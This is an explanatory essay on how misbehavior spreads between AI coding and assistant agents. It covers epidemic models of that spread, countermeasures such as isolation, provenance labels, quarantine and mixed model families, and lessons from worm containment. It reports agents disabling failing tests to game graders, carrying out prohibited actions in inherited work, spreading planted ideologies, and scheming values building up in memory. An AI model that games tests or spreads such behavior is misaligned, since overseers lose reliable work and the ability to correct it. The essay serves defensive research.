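# Limiting the spread of behavior between AI agents: separate contexts, provenance labels, quarantine and mixed models

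## How AI agents pick up behavior from one another, and four ways to limit it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and send messages over many steps, towards a goal that a person has set. Developers increasingly run agents in groups, such as several on one software project, where the agents read each other's output. Sometimes an agent adopts another's way of working along with its facts, even if the adopting agent's instructions forbid working that way. Behavioral contagion occurs when an agent adopts a behavior because it received another agent's output.

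Designers can limit the spread of behavior between agents in four broad ways. They can keep the agents' contexts and memories separate, label text with its origin, hold back entries in shared stores until someone has checked them, or build the group from several different models. All four hinder collaboration, because agents work together through the same reading and writing that spreads the behavior.

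### Instances, contexts and memories

A language model's weights are numbers set during training, and ordinary use doesn't change them. An instance is one running copy of the model, and a company can run thousands of instances on the same weights at once. These instances differ mostly in their context, which is all the text an instance has available when it produces its next output. The context includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the task, the files the instance has opened, the results of its commands and any messages from other agents. Apart from some randomness, the weights and the context determine the output, so a new paragraph in the context can change what an agent does without any change to its weights.

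A context normally ends with its session, but memory outlasts it, usually as a file or database that the agent writes to and reads later. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages a memory entry goes through. The agent writes the entry, and the system stores it, often compressing it or merging it with others. Perhaps weeks later, a search retrieves the entry and places it in a new context, where it influences plans and the choice of tools. Entries can gain authority during this process. The survey describes tests in which stored notes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had, and it warns that a system that distills an entry into a general lesson may also retrieve that lesson more readily.

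An agent may act on a note that nobody with authority wrote, partly because its model receives both instructions and working documents as natural language in the same context window. Conventional software, by contrast, keeps program code separate from data. Developers mark the parts of the window with delimiters and role labels, but these "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem.

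Perfect separation would probably still leave some of the influence. Language models readily imitate solutions in their context, so a teammate's finished code can act as a demonstration even if it contains no instructions.

### Six agents and a failing test

Suppose six coding agents, all instances of one model, work on the same software project. They share a repository and a notes file that each agent reads when it starts. Their instructions forbid tampering with tests. One test keeps failing because the test itself is wrong. After several honest attempts to pass it, agent 1 disables the test, and the automatic check passes. Agent 1 then writes in the notes file that the quickest way to finish is to disable the failing test. Agent 2 reads the note, disables a different failing test and adds a line confirming that the method works. When agent 3 starts, it reads both agents' recommendations.

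In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up reward hacking, which is earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, from one another. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited any bypass and told agents to stop and report a task they could not complete as specified. Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check had marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.

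Vaid offers two explanations. The record may act as permission because it shows that the system approved a forbidden solution, and agents often cited that approval in their written reasoning. It may also supply a method, since a cheat is the only code in view that passes every test. Both probably contribute. A single sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat without seeing an example, which supports the permission explanation. But most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected, which permission alone does not explain. Agent 1's note would provide both permission and a method.

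The result comes only from programming problems with one faulty test each, and it depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

### The channels

A channel is any path by which one agent's output can reach another's context, whether or not anyone intended it. The main ones are these:

- Direct messages. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, put six coding agents in one sandbox and gave the first of them an ideology to spread, with private messages as its only tool. In many runs the other agents went on to write that ideology into their memory file.
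- Shared files, such as code, plans and notes. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, observed cheating pass through code that agents used as a reference, and through plans in plain language that one agent wrote and another carried out.
- Persistent memory, either common to several agents or private to one. Private memory can still take part in a chain. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes personal assistants that never communicate with one another, yet a poisoned file alters one assistant's memory and the effect travels on through successive hand-offs.
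- Files that the software loads into the system prompt. Some agent frameworks keep a file of the agent's goals and character which the agent itself can edit, and insert it at every start.
- Shared networks and services. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, started two supposedly separate containers with the default settings of a coding-agent tool and read a file in one from the other. They took their motivation partly from the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated over a message board that nobody had authorized.

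Behavior can also spread through ordinary application data. In a pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that could not message each other still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

Some channels spread behavior more readily than others. Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran chains of agents that met in pairs and lost their context between sessions. An agent passed on the planted text in 55% of attempts when the text was stored in its system-prompt file, and in 17% when it was in an ordinary file. The lower rate was mostly because the agent never brought the matter up with its next partner. So it matters a good deal whether the six agents can choose to open their notes file or the software loads it into their context at every start.

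### Exposure, adoption and onward transmission

Contagion, the spread of a behavior from one agent to another, takes three steps, each of which can fail separately. The first is exposure, when text showing the behavior enters an agent's context. The second is adoption, when the agent takes up the behavior. The adoption probability, q, is the chance that an exposed agent does so. The third is onward transmission, when the agent's own output exposes another agent to the behavior. Each passage from one agent to the next is a hop, and the first agent to show the behavior is the seed.

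In the example, agent 2 might never open the notes file, or it might read the note and report the faulty test instead of disabling it. It might also disable the test and write nothing down, but in a shared repository this is less likely to stop the spread, because agent 3 can find the disabled test in the code. Together, the steps determine the reproduction number, which is the average number of other agents that one affected agent affects in a population not yet affected.

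A low rate of misbehavior in agents working alone is weak evidence about q. Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios, each with one prohibited action available. Some agents received a normal task, some received the harmful request directly, and others inherited half-finished work that was heading toward the prohibited action and were told only to continue. Across the four model set-ups in the main comparison, agents carried out the prohibited action in 0–5% of the normal tasks and 40–95% of the inherited ones. Inherited work also led to harm more often than direct requests did, by 5 to 45 percentage points.

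Each scenario ran only once per condition, and Wu and colleagues calculate that zero harmful runs in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.9%. The inherited work came from a model with weakened refusals, so it may not resemble what a normal agent leaves behind when it goes wrong. Even so, the gap between normal and inherited tasks is wide enough to suggest that starting a bad strategy and following one are separate propensities.

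Hu and colleagues studied how cheating passes along chains of agents in which each agent saw only its predecessor's passing code. On hard problems, the cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of cheat became more common at each step in the chain, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive. Over the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats.

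Adoption rates from different studies are not directly comparable because they measure adoption differently. Vaid counted code that gamed the faulty test, and Wu and colleagues counted prohibited actions that the agent carried out. In the six-agent experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent only if its final memory file clearly advocated the planted ideology.

### The four measures

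Context isolation reduces agents' exposure to one another by giving them separate contexts, memories, files and networks, which leaves fewer channels between them. Each of the six agents would have its own copy of the repository and its own notes, and only finished work would reach the others. That finished work is still a channel, and it can include a disabled test. Wiping an agent's memory between sessions is also a form of isolation, since it separates the agent from its own past and can stop it from passing on what it picked up earlier. The infrastructure has to enforce the separation, because giving agents separate tasks does not by itself keep them apart, as the two containers showed.

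A provenance label is a mark on a piece of text or a memory entry that records who or what produced it. It is meant to limit adoption rather than exposure. Agent 2 would still read the note, but with a line stating that another agent wrote it and no person approved it. The model may weigh that information or ignore it. A program outside the model can also use the label to decide which entries may authorize an action, which relies less on the model's judgment. A label doesn't show whether the advice is good. Agent 1 is a genuine member of the team, so the label on its note would be accurate even though the note is bad advice. Wu and colleagues make the same point about authentication, since a recognized sender may itself be affected.

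Quarantine holds back new entries, or cuts off an agent or a shared store (any memory, repository or database that several agents read and write), until a person or an automated system has checked them. Holding back agent 1's note prevents other agents from being exposed to it, while cutting off agent 1 later prevents onward transmission. Unlike isolation, quarantine is temporary, and it works only if the check catches the problem. If the check comes after agents 2 and 3 have read the note and written lines of their own, removing agent 1's entry leaves those lines in place.

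A mixed population runs on models from more than one family, where a family is a set of models that descend from the same base model or the same developer's line. Mixing leaves the channels open, in the hope that some recipients have a low q and the behavior therefore reaches fewer agents. Models do differ: after seeing three submissions from the same cheating source, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51.5% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.8%. Vaid's experiments found roughly the reverse, with the OpenAI models copying cheats and the one Anthropic model never doing so, though they used different versions and a different kind of cheat. A designer therefore can't simply look up which family is more resistant. Mixing hedges against that uncertainty, but if the designer could identify the more resistant model beforehand, a group made up entirely of that model would do better.

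### Planted payloads and deviations that arise unprompted

In most experiments, a researcher writes or generates the harmful text and gives it to the first agent. In *Mind Viruses*, an automated search refined the text over many generations until it spread well. *Share-Borne AI Virus* likewise assumes an adversary who prepares the first file. Agent 1, by contrast, wrote its note itself during ordinary work.

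Planted texts and ordinary notes can call for different defenses. The planted texts in *Mind Viruses* typically included instructions to copy them onward, which helped some models recognize them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were highly resistant in the chains because they treated self-replication as a violation in itself. A note about a failing test spreads because it is useful. It contains no request to pass it on, so a filter that looks for copying instructions would let it through.

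There is less evidence about cases where nobody planted the initial behavior, but some exists. Hu and colleagues' agents learned to cheat during training, where a fallible evaluator rewarded them for it, and no attacker inserted anything into their later exchanges. The cheating did not arise entirely naturally, however, because the researchers had first trained the models on documents about the test environment. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but in one left the record empty and let live agents fill it. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents cheated after being told that passing code would be accepted.

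Misaligned agents, whose goals differ from those of their developers, could spread bad behavior by accident or on purpose. An agent might drift into a bad habit that others imitate. A capable agent with its own aims might also write messages to persuade other agents, and these would resemble a planted payload more than a careless note.

Those 133 agents illustrate a further problem, since none of them had seen a teammate's work. Instances of one model in similar contexts tend to make similar choices, good or bad. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on building a game, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. All six agents in the example could likewise disable the faulty test on the same morning without reading anything from one another. Isolation cannot prevent this, because the behavior is not passing between agents. Using a mix of models might, if they do not share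 the weakness. Without a record of what each agent read and when, the same behavior in six agents is therefore only weak evidence of contagion.

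## What epidemic models predict for each measure

An epidemic model treats the start of a behavior and its spread as separate processes, so it can show where each of the four measures acts. Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab published such a model for language-model agents in September 2026, adapting the standard mathematics of infectious disease. The formulas are simple enough to work out by hand, but nobody has measured most of the quantities in them in a real deployment.

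### Sessions and seeds

The model follows individual sessions, each of which is in one of four states:

- Susceptible: the session has a clean context.
- Exposed: it has received text that carries the bad behavior but has not acted on it.
- Infected: it continues the behavior in its actions or output, and can expose other sessions.
- Recovered: it has returned to normal, because the agent corrected itself or because someone reset it or cut it off.

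Recovery gives no lasting immunity. A reset session can read the same note the next day and become infected again.

A session can also become infected without any exposure, as agent 1 did when it disabled the failing test. Let p be the chance that this happens at one decision, and let M be the number of decisions that all the agents make over some period. If the decisions are independent, then

chance of at least one seed = 1 − (1 − p)^M

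With p at 1 in 10,000 and M at 10,000, the chance of at least one seed is about 63%. A deviation too rare to show up in testing can therefore be likely somewhere in a large deployment. Real failures tend to cluster, because sessions share prompts, tasks and model versions. For the same average p, clustering lowers the chance of any seed appearing, but when one does, several others may appear with it.

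### The reproduction number

Let d be the average number of handoffs during an affected session's life, where a handoff is an occasion on which another session takes in its output. It equals the rate of handoffs divided by the rate of recovery. If all the agents belong to one model family, the reproduction number is

R0 = dq

where q is the adoption probability. When R0 is below 1, each round of transmission is smaller than the last on average, and one seed leads to a cascade of 1/(1 − R0) sessions on average, counting the seed. When R0 is above 1, a cascade may keep growing until it runs out of susceptible sessions or someone stops it.

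Training agents to start fewer bad behaviors makes outbreaks rarer, but each outbreak can still spread just as far because the seed rate p does not appear in R0. Wu and colleagues therefore want developers to also train agents to resist and correct bad behavior from other agents.

In an epidemic model, context isolation lowers the rate of handoffs. Provenance labels lower q if recipients heed them. Quarantine lowers the rate of handoffs when it holds back a bad entry, and raises the rate of recovery when it cuts off or resets an affected agent. Mixing model families changes q for each pairing of source and recipient.

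The following example uses illustrative numbers. An affected session makes four handoffs, and a recipient adopts the behavior half the time.

| Change | d | q | R0 | Average cascade from one seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | No finite average |
| Half as many contacts | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | No finite average |
| Labels that cut q to 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 sessions |
| Resets twice as fast | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | No finite average |
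| Half as many contacts, plus labels | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 sessions |

Labels do best among the single measures only because the example assumes a larger cut for them. R0 is a product, so halving any one factor halves R0, and the effects of combined measures multiply. An R0 of exactly 1 is a poor target because, although every cascade eventually dies out, some grow so large first that the average cascade size is infinite.

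The same arithmetic applies to screening. If a check catches some fraction of the bad entries before any agent reads them, R0 falls by that fraction. To bring R0 below 1, the check has to catch more than half of the bad entries if R0 starts at 2, and more than 80% if it starts at 5.

### Shared stores and lasting files

A notes file that everyone reads makes d grow with the size of the group. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) applies the same product to AI trading agents, multiplying the number of agents that read each message by the chance that a reader adopts the planted text and passes it on. It estimates that chance from published success rates of prompt injection (text planted to make a model follow an attacker's instructions). These are upper estimates because a successful injection need not be passed on. The lowest rate was 10.7%, for Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, ten readers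 per message were enough to raise the reproduction number above 1, and with 20 readers one affected agent had an 85% chance of starting an outbreak.

Labels alone are unlikely to protect a large group that shares one file. If 1,000 agents read every entry, q would have to stay below about 0.1%. Splitting the readers into smaller groups looks much easier than keeping q that low.

A quarantine can in principle bring the number to zero. *EVOMAL* (2026) models coding agents that write reusable skills into a library and later copy from them. It proves that the spread dies out if a signed quarantine controls what agents write back. In practice, this depends on what is checked before signing, because a gate that checks only authorship would sign agent 1's note.

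The benefit of faster resets depends on where the behavior is stored. In the model, a recovered session stops exposing others, but in practice agents can keep reading a note long after the session that wrote it has ended. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulates 30 assistants whose users exchange files. In one run, a single file directly affected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. In another, one branch of the spread stalled for 23 steps, then resumed because the affected files were still in circulation. An operator who resets the agents but leaves the files in place would gain much less than the table suggests.

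### Several model families

A single q is not enough when there is more than one family, so Wu and colleagues use a next-generation matrix. For each pair of source and recipient families, this table gives the average number of sessions in the recipient family that one affected session in the source family affects. R0 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the number of affected sessions grows per round once each family's share of them has stopped changing.

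Suppose the group in the example consists of two equal families, and q is 0.5 within a family and 0.1 between families. Under random mixing, an affected session makes two handoffs to each family. On average, it affects 1 session in its own family and 0.2 in the other, so R0 is 1.2. With three equal families, it affects 0.67 sessions in its own family and 0.13 in each of the others, so R0 is 0.93 and the average cascade is 15 sessions. Each additional family lowers R0 by less, and R0 never falls below 0.4.

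This benefit depends entirely on the assumption that models adopt behavior less readily from other families than from their own. If adoption depends only on the recipient, R0 is d times the average q, and two families that each have a q of 0.5 still give 2. The assumed 0.1 may be optimistic. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, the inherited work came from a Qwen model, yet DeepSeek and GLM models carried out the prohibited action in 40–85% of cases.

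Mixing can also make things worse. Consider an operator whose only family has a q of 0.2. R0 is 0.8, so cascades average five sessions. The operator now replaces half of the sessions with a family whose own q is 0.9, and q across families is again 0.1. The matrix becomes:

| Recipient | Source in old family | Source in new family |
|---|---|---|
| Old family | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| New family | 0.2 | 1.8 |

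The matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the mixed group's R0, is about 1.83. The new family can sustain an outbreak by itself, even though it makes up only half of the group. A group made up entirely of the new family would have an R0 of 3.6, so mixing roughly halves R0 compared with choosing only the wrong model and more than doubles it compared with choosing only the right one.

*Contagion Networks* (2026) found something similar for a different kind of contagion, the spread of preferences among language models that act as evaluators. Agents from one family with varied prompts stayed below the threshold, while a mix of families exceeded it, with a largest eigenvalue of about 1.30. The paper attributes the difference to model diversity. But it tested only one family by itself, so the mix may have crossed the threshold because it included models that were more susceptible, as in the example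 above. The paper calls for repeating the single-family test with other models.

### More incidents, each of them smaller

Diversity may raise the chance of an incident but make each one smaller. Suppose each model family has a 10% chance of a flaw that leads its agents to disable tests on a certain kind of project. If all agents come from one family, there is a 10% chance that every agent has the flaw. With three equally sized families whose flaws are independent, the chance that at least one family has the flaw rises to 27%, but in about nine out of ten of those cases only a third of the agents have it. The expected share of flawed agents is 10% either way. If q across families is low, the behavior also stays mostly within the family where it began.

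Neither effect is certain, because a highly susceptible model family can make incidents larger and families can share a flaw. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a comparison of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Accepting more frequent incidents to keep each one small is worthwhile mainly for harms that grow with the number of agents involved. An attack that needs hundreds of agents is harder if incidents stay small. But a single agent can leak a password or delete a database, so for harms like these, more frequent incidents are worse.

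### Testing the assumptions

The formula R0 = dq assumes that each contact is an independent chance to adopt the behavior. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They gave two small models a forecast of the next day's temperature, told them how many of ten peers had accepted it, and measured how likely the models were to accept it too. Acceptance followed an S-curve, barely rising with the first few endorsements and then climbing steeply. An agent that almost never copies one colleague may therefore copy five who agree, and an R0 calculated from single contacts would not account for this.

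The same experiment gives labels some support, because describing peers as unreliable made acceptance harder, though not impossible. A plausible forecast needed about 3 endorsements from expert peers to have a 50% chance of acceptance, and about 9.4 from peers described as unreliable.

Late quarantine looks weaker. Banerjee and Moghaddas simulated groups of 30 agents in which permanent believers brought the group to consensus. When they then removed those believers, the rest kept the belief. The models were much smaller than those in current agents, and accepting a weather forecast is very different from disabling a test, so the numbers themselves probably don't apply to current agents.

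Data from MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, also suggest that q changes with exposure. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) fitted a curve to more than 10,000 cascades there, nearly all of which were repeated phrases and other text. The fitted coefficients imply an adoption probability of about 1% after one exposure and 9% after ten, with each further exposure adding less. A separate analysis of the same data found that agents with more past exposures adopted at a lower rate, perhaps because the agents most likely to adopt had already done so.

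A group's average threshold can be a misleading guide to whether a behavior will spread, even if each agent responds predictably. In a threshold model, an agent adopts a behavior once enough others have. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) explains that a group with a high average threshold can still cascade if the thresholds have the right spread. For example, ten agents might have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The agent at 0 starts, the agent at 1 follows, and eventually all ten adopt. If the second agent's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the cascade stops after one agent, although the average rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. This is another reason for caution about mixing models, since a varied group may contain both an agent that starts the cascade and the followers that sustain it.

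Random mixing is also unrealistic. In the 30-assistant simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of affected assistants never affected another, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Such unevenness changes the risk of an outbreak even if R0 stays the same. With an R0 of 2, one seed starts an outbreak about 91% of the time if every affected session makes exactly four handoffs and each succeeds half the time. If transmission is as uneven as in the runs with Kimi-K2.6, the chance is about 30%, but the outbreaks that do start can grow abruptly. The runs with GPT-5.6 Luna showed no such unevenness. Where transmission is uneven, screening the output of the most widely read agents should prevent more transmissions than screening the same number of agents at random.

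The shape of the network matters in other ways:

- Banerjee and Moghaddas compared networks with equal numbers of links. The belief reached 67% of agents on average when neighbors were linked to one another, and 43% when links were close to random. Dividing agents into tight teams may therefore help the behavior spread within a team, and the benefit of isolation comes from cutting the links between teams.
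- *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 1,000 agents deciding whether to share a post. On a random network with two links per agent on average, the final number of sharers rose smoothly with the number of seeds. With five links per agent, it jumped at a tipping point. R0 describes what follows from one early case, so it gives no warning of a jump like this.

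The formula also assumes that agents have no shared cause of failure. However, instances of one model can fail together without any contact, a risk that *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls monoculture collapse.

Shared inputs have a similar effect. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* measured how three models traded after a fake headline, then simulated a market in which the headline reached nearly every agent directly. The headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and 92% with 200. The OpenAI and Google models came within 8 percentage points of these rates, so mixing the three would have changed little. But when the input copied the false report that hackers posted from the Associated Press's account in 2013, the OpenAI model nearly always held its shares while the other two sold, so a mix would probably have helped.

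*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that some common risk can remain even when every agent runs a different model and receives independent shocks, provided that the strength of the agents' reactions varies with their environment.

### Behaviors that are good at spreading

In the model, the behavior also stays fixed, although agents rewrite what they pass on and some versions spread better than others. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, based an argument on this kind of selection in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research, May 2025). He is concerned that an AI system that is aligned at the start of its deployment, or that schemes (pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developers) only occasionally, may become a consistent schemer through its long-term memory.

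The argument is that most passing motives give an instance no reason to influence later ones, but an instance that wants long-term influence has one, because later instances that share its values can continue its work. Such values may therefore be especially likely to end up in memory, and many of them are dangerous. In Mallen's example, an AI system dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and occasionally leaves a prominent note about it for future instances. The notes accumulate until the concern is strong enough to motivate sabotage. A test before deployment could miss this because the notes would not yet have built up.

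Several of Mallen's countermeasures are forms of isolation. Developers could keep several independent memory banks, run some instances without memory, or delete memories periodically. In the epidemic model, separate banks reduce handoffs and deletion speeds recovery. Mallen also proposes a monitor that is a copy of the same AI system without access to its memories. The monitor can't absorb the values stored there, but it may miss a bad action because it lacks the context. Asking the system to inspect its own memory costs less to run, but the system may stop reporting a value once it shares it.

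Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" and had seen no clear example of it. On the Alignment Forum, one commenter objected to *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, expecting selection among text memories to be weaker and more benign than selection during training. The commenter argued that if training has not produced a power-seeking model, memory probably won't either, and that developers should expect sloppy work and reward hacking to spread first. Selection for long-term schemes would also be slow, because each round takes a long time, and memories that spread quickly would outcompete them.

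Someone in the thread replied that deployment differs from training because the work persists. An agent that will return to a project has an obvious reason to protect its current aims, and an ambitious task could give it a dangerous goal even if nothing had selected for that goal. The commenter agreed that long-term thinking comes more naturally in deployment but still doubted that ordinary text memories would turn current models into schemers.

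So far the evidence fits the commenter's near-term prediction better. Vaid and Hu and colleagues found that cheating on tests spread between agents, and the ideologies that spread in *Mind Viruses* were planted. But the countermeasures would help whoever is right about scheming, since separate memories and resets would limit the spread of cheating too. The general idea is older than Mallen's post, which mentions the Machines vs Memes project from the 2022 AI Safety Camp. *Machines vs Memes Part 3* argues that power-seeking agents could pass on that tendency to others under mild conditions.

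### What nobody has measured

No one yet knows how often agents in ordinary deployments start bad behaviors. Wu and colleagues call their figure for normal tasks only a pilot estimate, and their adoption figures don't measure whether the affected agents would have passed the behavior on. They leave measuring handoff rates, recovery rates and R0 to future experiments on groups of agents.

Some papers use assumed values where measurements are missing. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks, combines measured attack success rates with assumptions of five contacts and a 5% chance of cleanup per cycle to estimate an R0 of 21–32. Assuming a 50% chance of cleanup instead would divide that estimate by ten.

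*Share-Borne AI Virus* comes closer to a measurement. In its 30-assistant simulations, each assistant affected early went on to affect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. These estimates rest on 19–30 early cases per model and on an attack the researchers had tuned to each model, so they may be a poor guide to how an unplanned note on a failing test would spread.

Handoffs in a real system are hard to count because agents can affect each other in more than one way. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* separates technical links, through which one compromised agent can compromise another, from conversations in which one agent persuades another. Under a stated condition on how infectious each is, the two contributions add up. If each contributes 0.6, an audit of the technical links alone would put the system below the threshold, when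 the true figure of 1.2 is above it.

For mixed populations, the most important unmeasured number is q across families. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* lists as open problems how often the same planted text succeeds against both models in a pair and the reproduction number on real channels. Until someone measures adoption in both directions between two particular families, an operator can't tell whether a mix of them is closer to the example with an R0 of 0.93 or the one with 1.83.

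## What the containment of computer worms showed

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between machines over a network without human help. Worms are a useful precedent for AI agents because researchers have measured how fast worms spread and tested defenses against them, while most of the equivalent measurements for agents are still unknown. Two outbreaks, Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003, show how little time defenders may have.

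### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002) traced its spread from the probes that infected machines sent into a large research network. The first version appeared on July 12, 2001 and did little damage, because every copy tried the same list of addresses in the same order. A variant that picked addresses at random began to spread on July 19. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 a minute.

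The Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's database software on January 25, 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 in total. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer spread faster because it fit in a single packet and didn't have to wait for a reply from each address it tried, as Code Red did, so its main limit was network capacity. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic led to canceled flights and failed cash machines.

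Many sites blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already reached nearly every vulnerable machine. Slammer was unusually easy to block because it used a network port that little else needed. If it had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm did.

### Patching as immunization

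Installing a patch immunizes a machine by removing the flaw that the worm needs. Microsoft had released patches for both flaws before the worms appeared, but too few people had installed them. After the first large Code Red outbreak, Moore, Shannon and claffy tested a random sample of 10,000 of the affected machines each day. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines grew by about 1.5% a day. The patched share rose substantially, from 32% to 64%, only when the worm returned on August 1.

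The second outbreak reached about 275,000 machines in its first day, fewer than the first outbreak, and *Code-Red* attributes the drop mainly to patching. Many machines were still unpatched, partly because their owners didn't know they were at risk. The number of infected machines rose and fell with the working day, which suggests that many were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server.

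Restarting a machine removed Code Red, which existed only in working memory. But the flaw it exploited remained, so the worm could reinfect the machine as soon as it was back online. On July 19, infected machines were sending so many probes that the worm infected many computers while they were being patched.

### How quickly a quarantine must act

People couldn't patch fast enough, so researchers turned to blocking worms automatically. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated two ways of doing this. An address blacklist drops all traffic from machines known to be infected. A content filter drops any traffic that contains a known signature, a piece of data that identifies the worm.

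The simulated worm resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes a second from each infected one. In the simulation, every machine on the internet took part in the defense. To keep infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in 95% of runs, a blacklist had to react within 20 minutes of each infection, while a content filter could take up to two hours.

The gap arises because a blacklist needs a new entry for every infected machine, while one signature blocks every copy of the worm. The 20-minute limit is the average time an infected machine takes to find a vulnerable one when it probes ten of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses each second. If the blacklist blocks a machine sooner than that, each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average (R0 is below 1). If it takes longer, the worm spreads more slowly but eventually reaches every vulnerable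 machine.

Faster worms leave much less time to react. At 100 probes a second, keeping infections to 10% required reacting within 3 minutes with blacklists or 18 minutes with filters. At 1,000 probes a second, even a filter had to start within about 2 minutes.

These results assume that the defense covers every path, and gaps in coverage made it much less effective. With a two-hour reaction time, filters at the edges of 75% of customer networks still let a Code Red-like worm infect over a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected networks kept infections below 5%, because those networks also carry other networks' traffic. But against a worm making 100 probes a second, filters at the top 100 networks could not keep infections below 18%, however fast they reacted, because the worm could still spread through the 0.3% of paths between networks that they did not cover.

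For agents, this favors placing checks where all traffic passes. In the example of the six coding agents, a check on the notes file covers every agent that reads it, while a check inside an agent protects only that agent. A second notes file that nobody monitors could defeat either kind of check.

### Limiting the rate of new connections

A throttle slows a worm without recognizing it. *Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) bases its throttle on the observation that an infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, while an uninfected one mostly contacts machines it has contacted recently.

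*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a program that lets a computer connect freely to the five machines it contacted most recently. The throttle queues connections to any other machine and releases about one a second. If the queue reaches 100, it blocks all further connection attempts. It stopped Nimda, a real worm, in a quarter of a second, after one connection had gone out. It took about five seconds to stop a test worm that made 20 attempts a second, and five connections got out in that time.

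A throttle protects other machines from its host, so its benefit depends on how many machines have one. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a test network of 16 vulnerable computers. Without throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it. With throttles on three quarters, it reached only about half of the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all 16 it did not spread at all.

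In early tests, the throttle let most of ordinary users' traffic pass without delay and flagged none of the recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's own network as a worm. When it does make a small error, it delays a connection instead of refusing it. This would be useful for agents too, because a useful note that arrives late usually does more good than one that a filter has deleted.

### Dividing a network into cells

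Some worms will get into a network, and segmentation is meant to confine them. *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) describes an organization's network divided into cells of one or more machines. A worm can spread freely inside a cell, but a device at the boundary blocks infected machines from contacting the rest of the network. Smaller cells, faster detection and fewer vulnerable machines per address help keep R0 below 1.

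Weaver and colleagues found the usual throttle setting too lenient. In their example, an organization has 256 vulnerable machines spread over about 65,000 addresses. A worm that made one attempt a second, half of them within the organization, would never trigger the throttle. The number of infected machines would still double every 8.5 minutes, and all of the vulnerable machines would be infected in under two hours. Lowering the limit to one attempt a minute would lengthen the doubling time to 8.5 hours, giving people time to notice and step in.

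To reach that lower limit, Weaver and colleagues' detector counts failed connections, because most addresses that a worm guesses don't respond. It could stop a scanning machine after fewer than ten attempts, with very few false alarms. They tested it on recorded traffic from a network of 6,000 machines, but they only had recordings from the link to the internet and none from inside the organization, where the cell boundaries would be.

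Two of their design rules apply directly to agents. First, every cell needs its own boundary device, because one unguarded machine can scan the whole organization. Many institutions with good firewalls caught worms through infected laptops or links to partner organizations. Second, the device should sit in the network, because a worm can disable protective software on a machine it has taken over. Similarly, an agent that can run commands shouldn't be able to edit the program that limits it.

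Weaver and colleagues found that simple warning messages between cells greatly reduced the spread even when R0 was above 1.

### Software diversity

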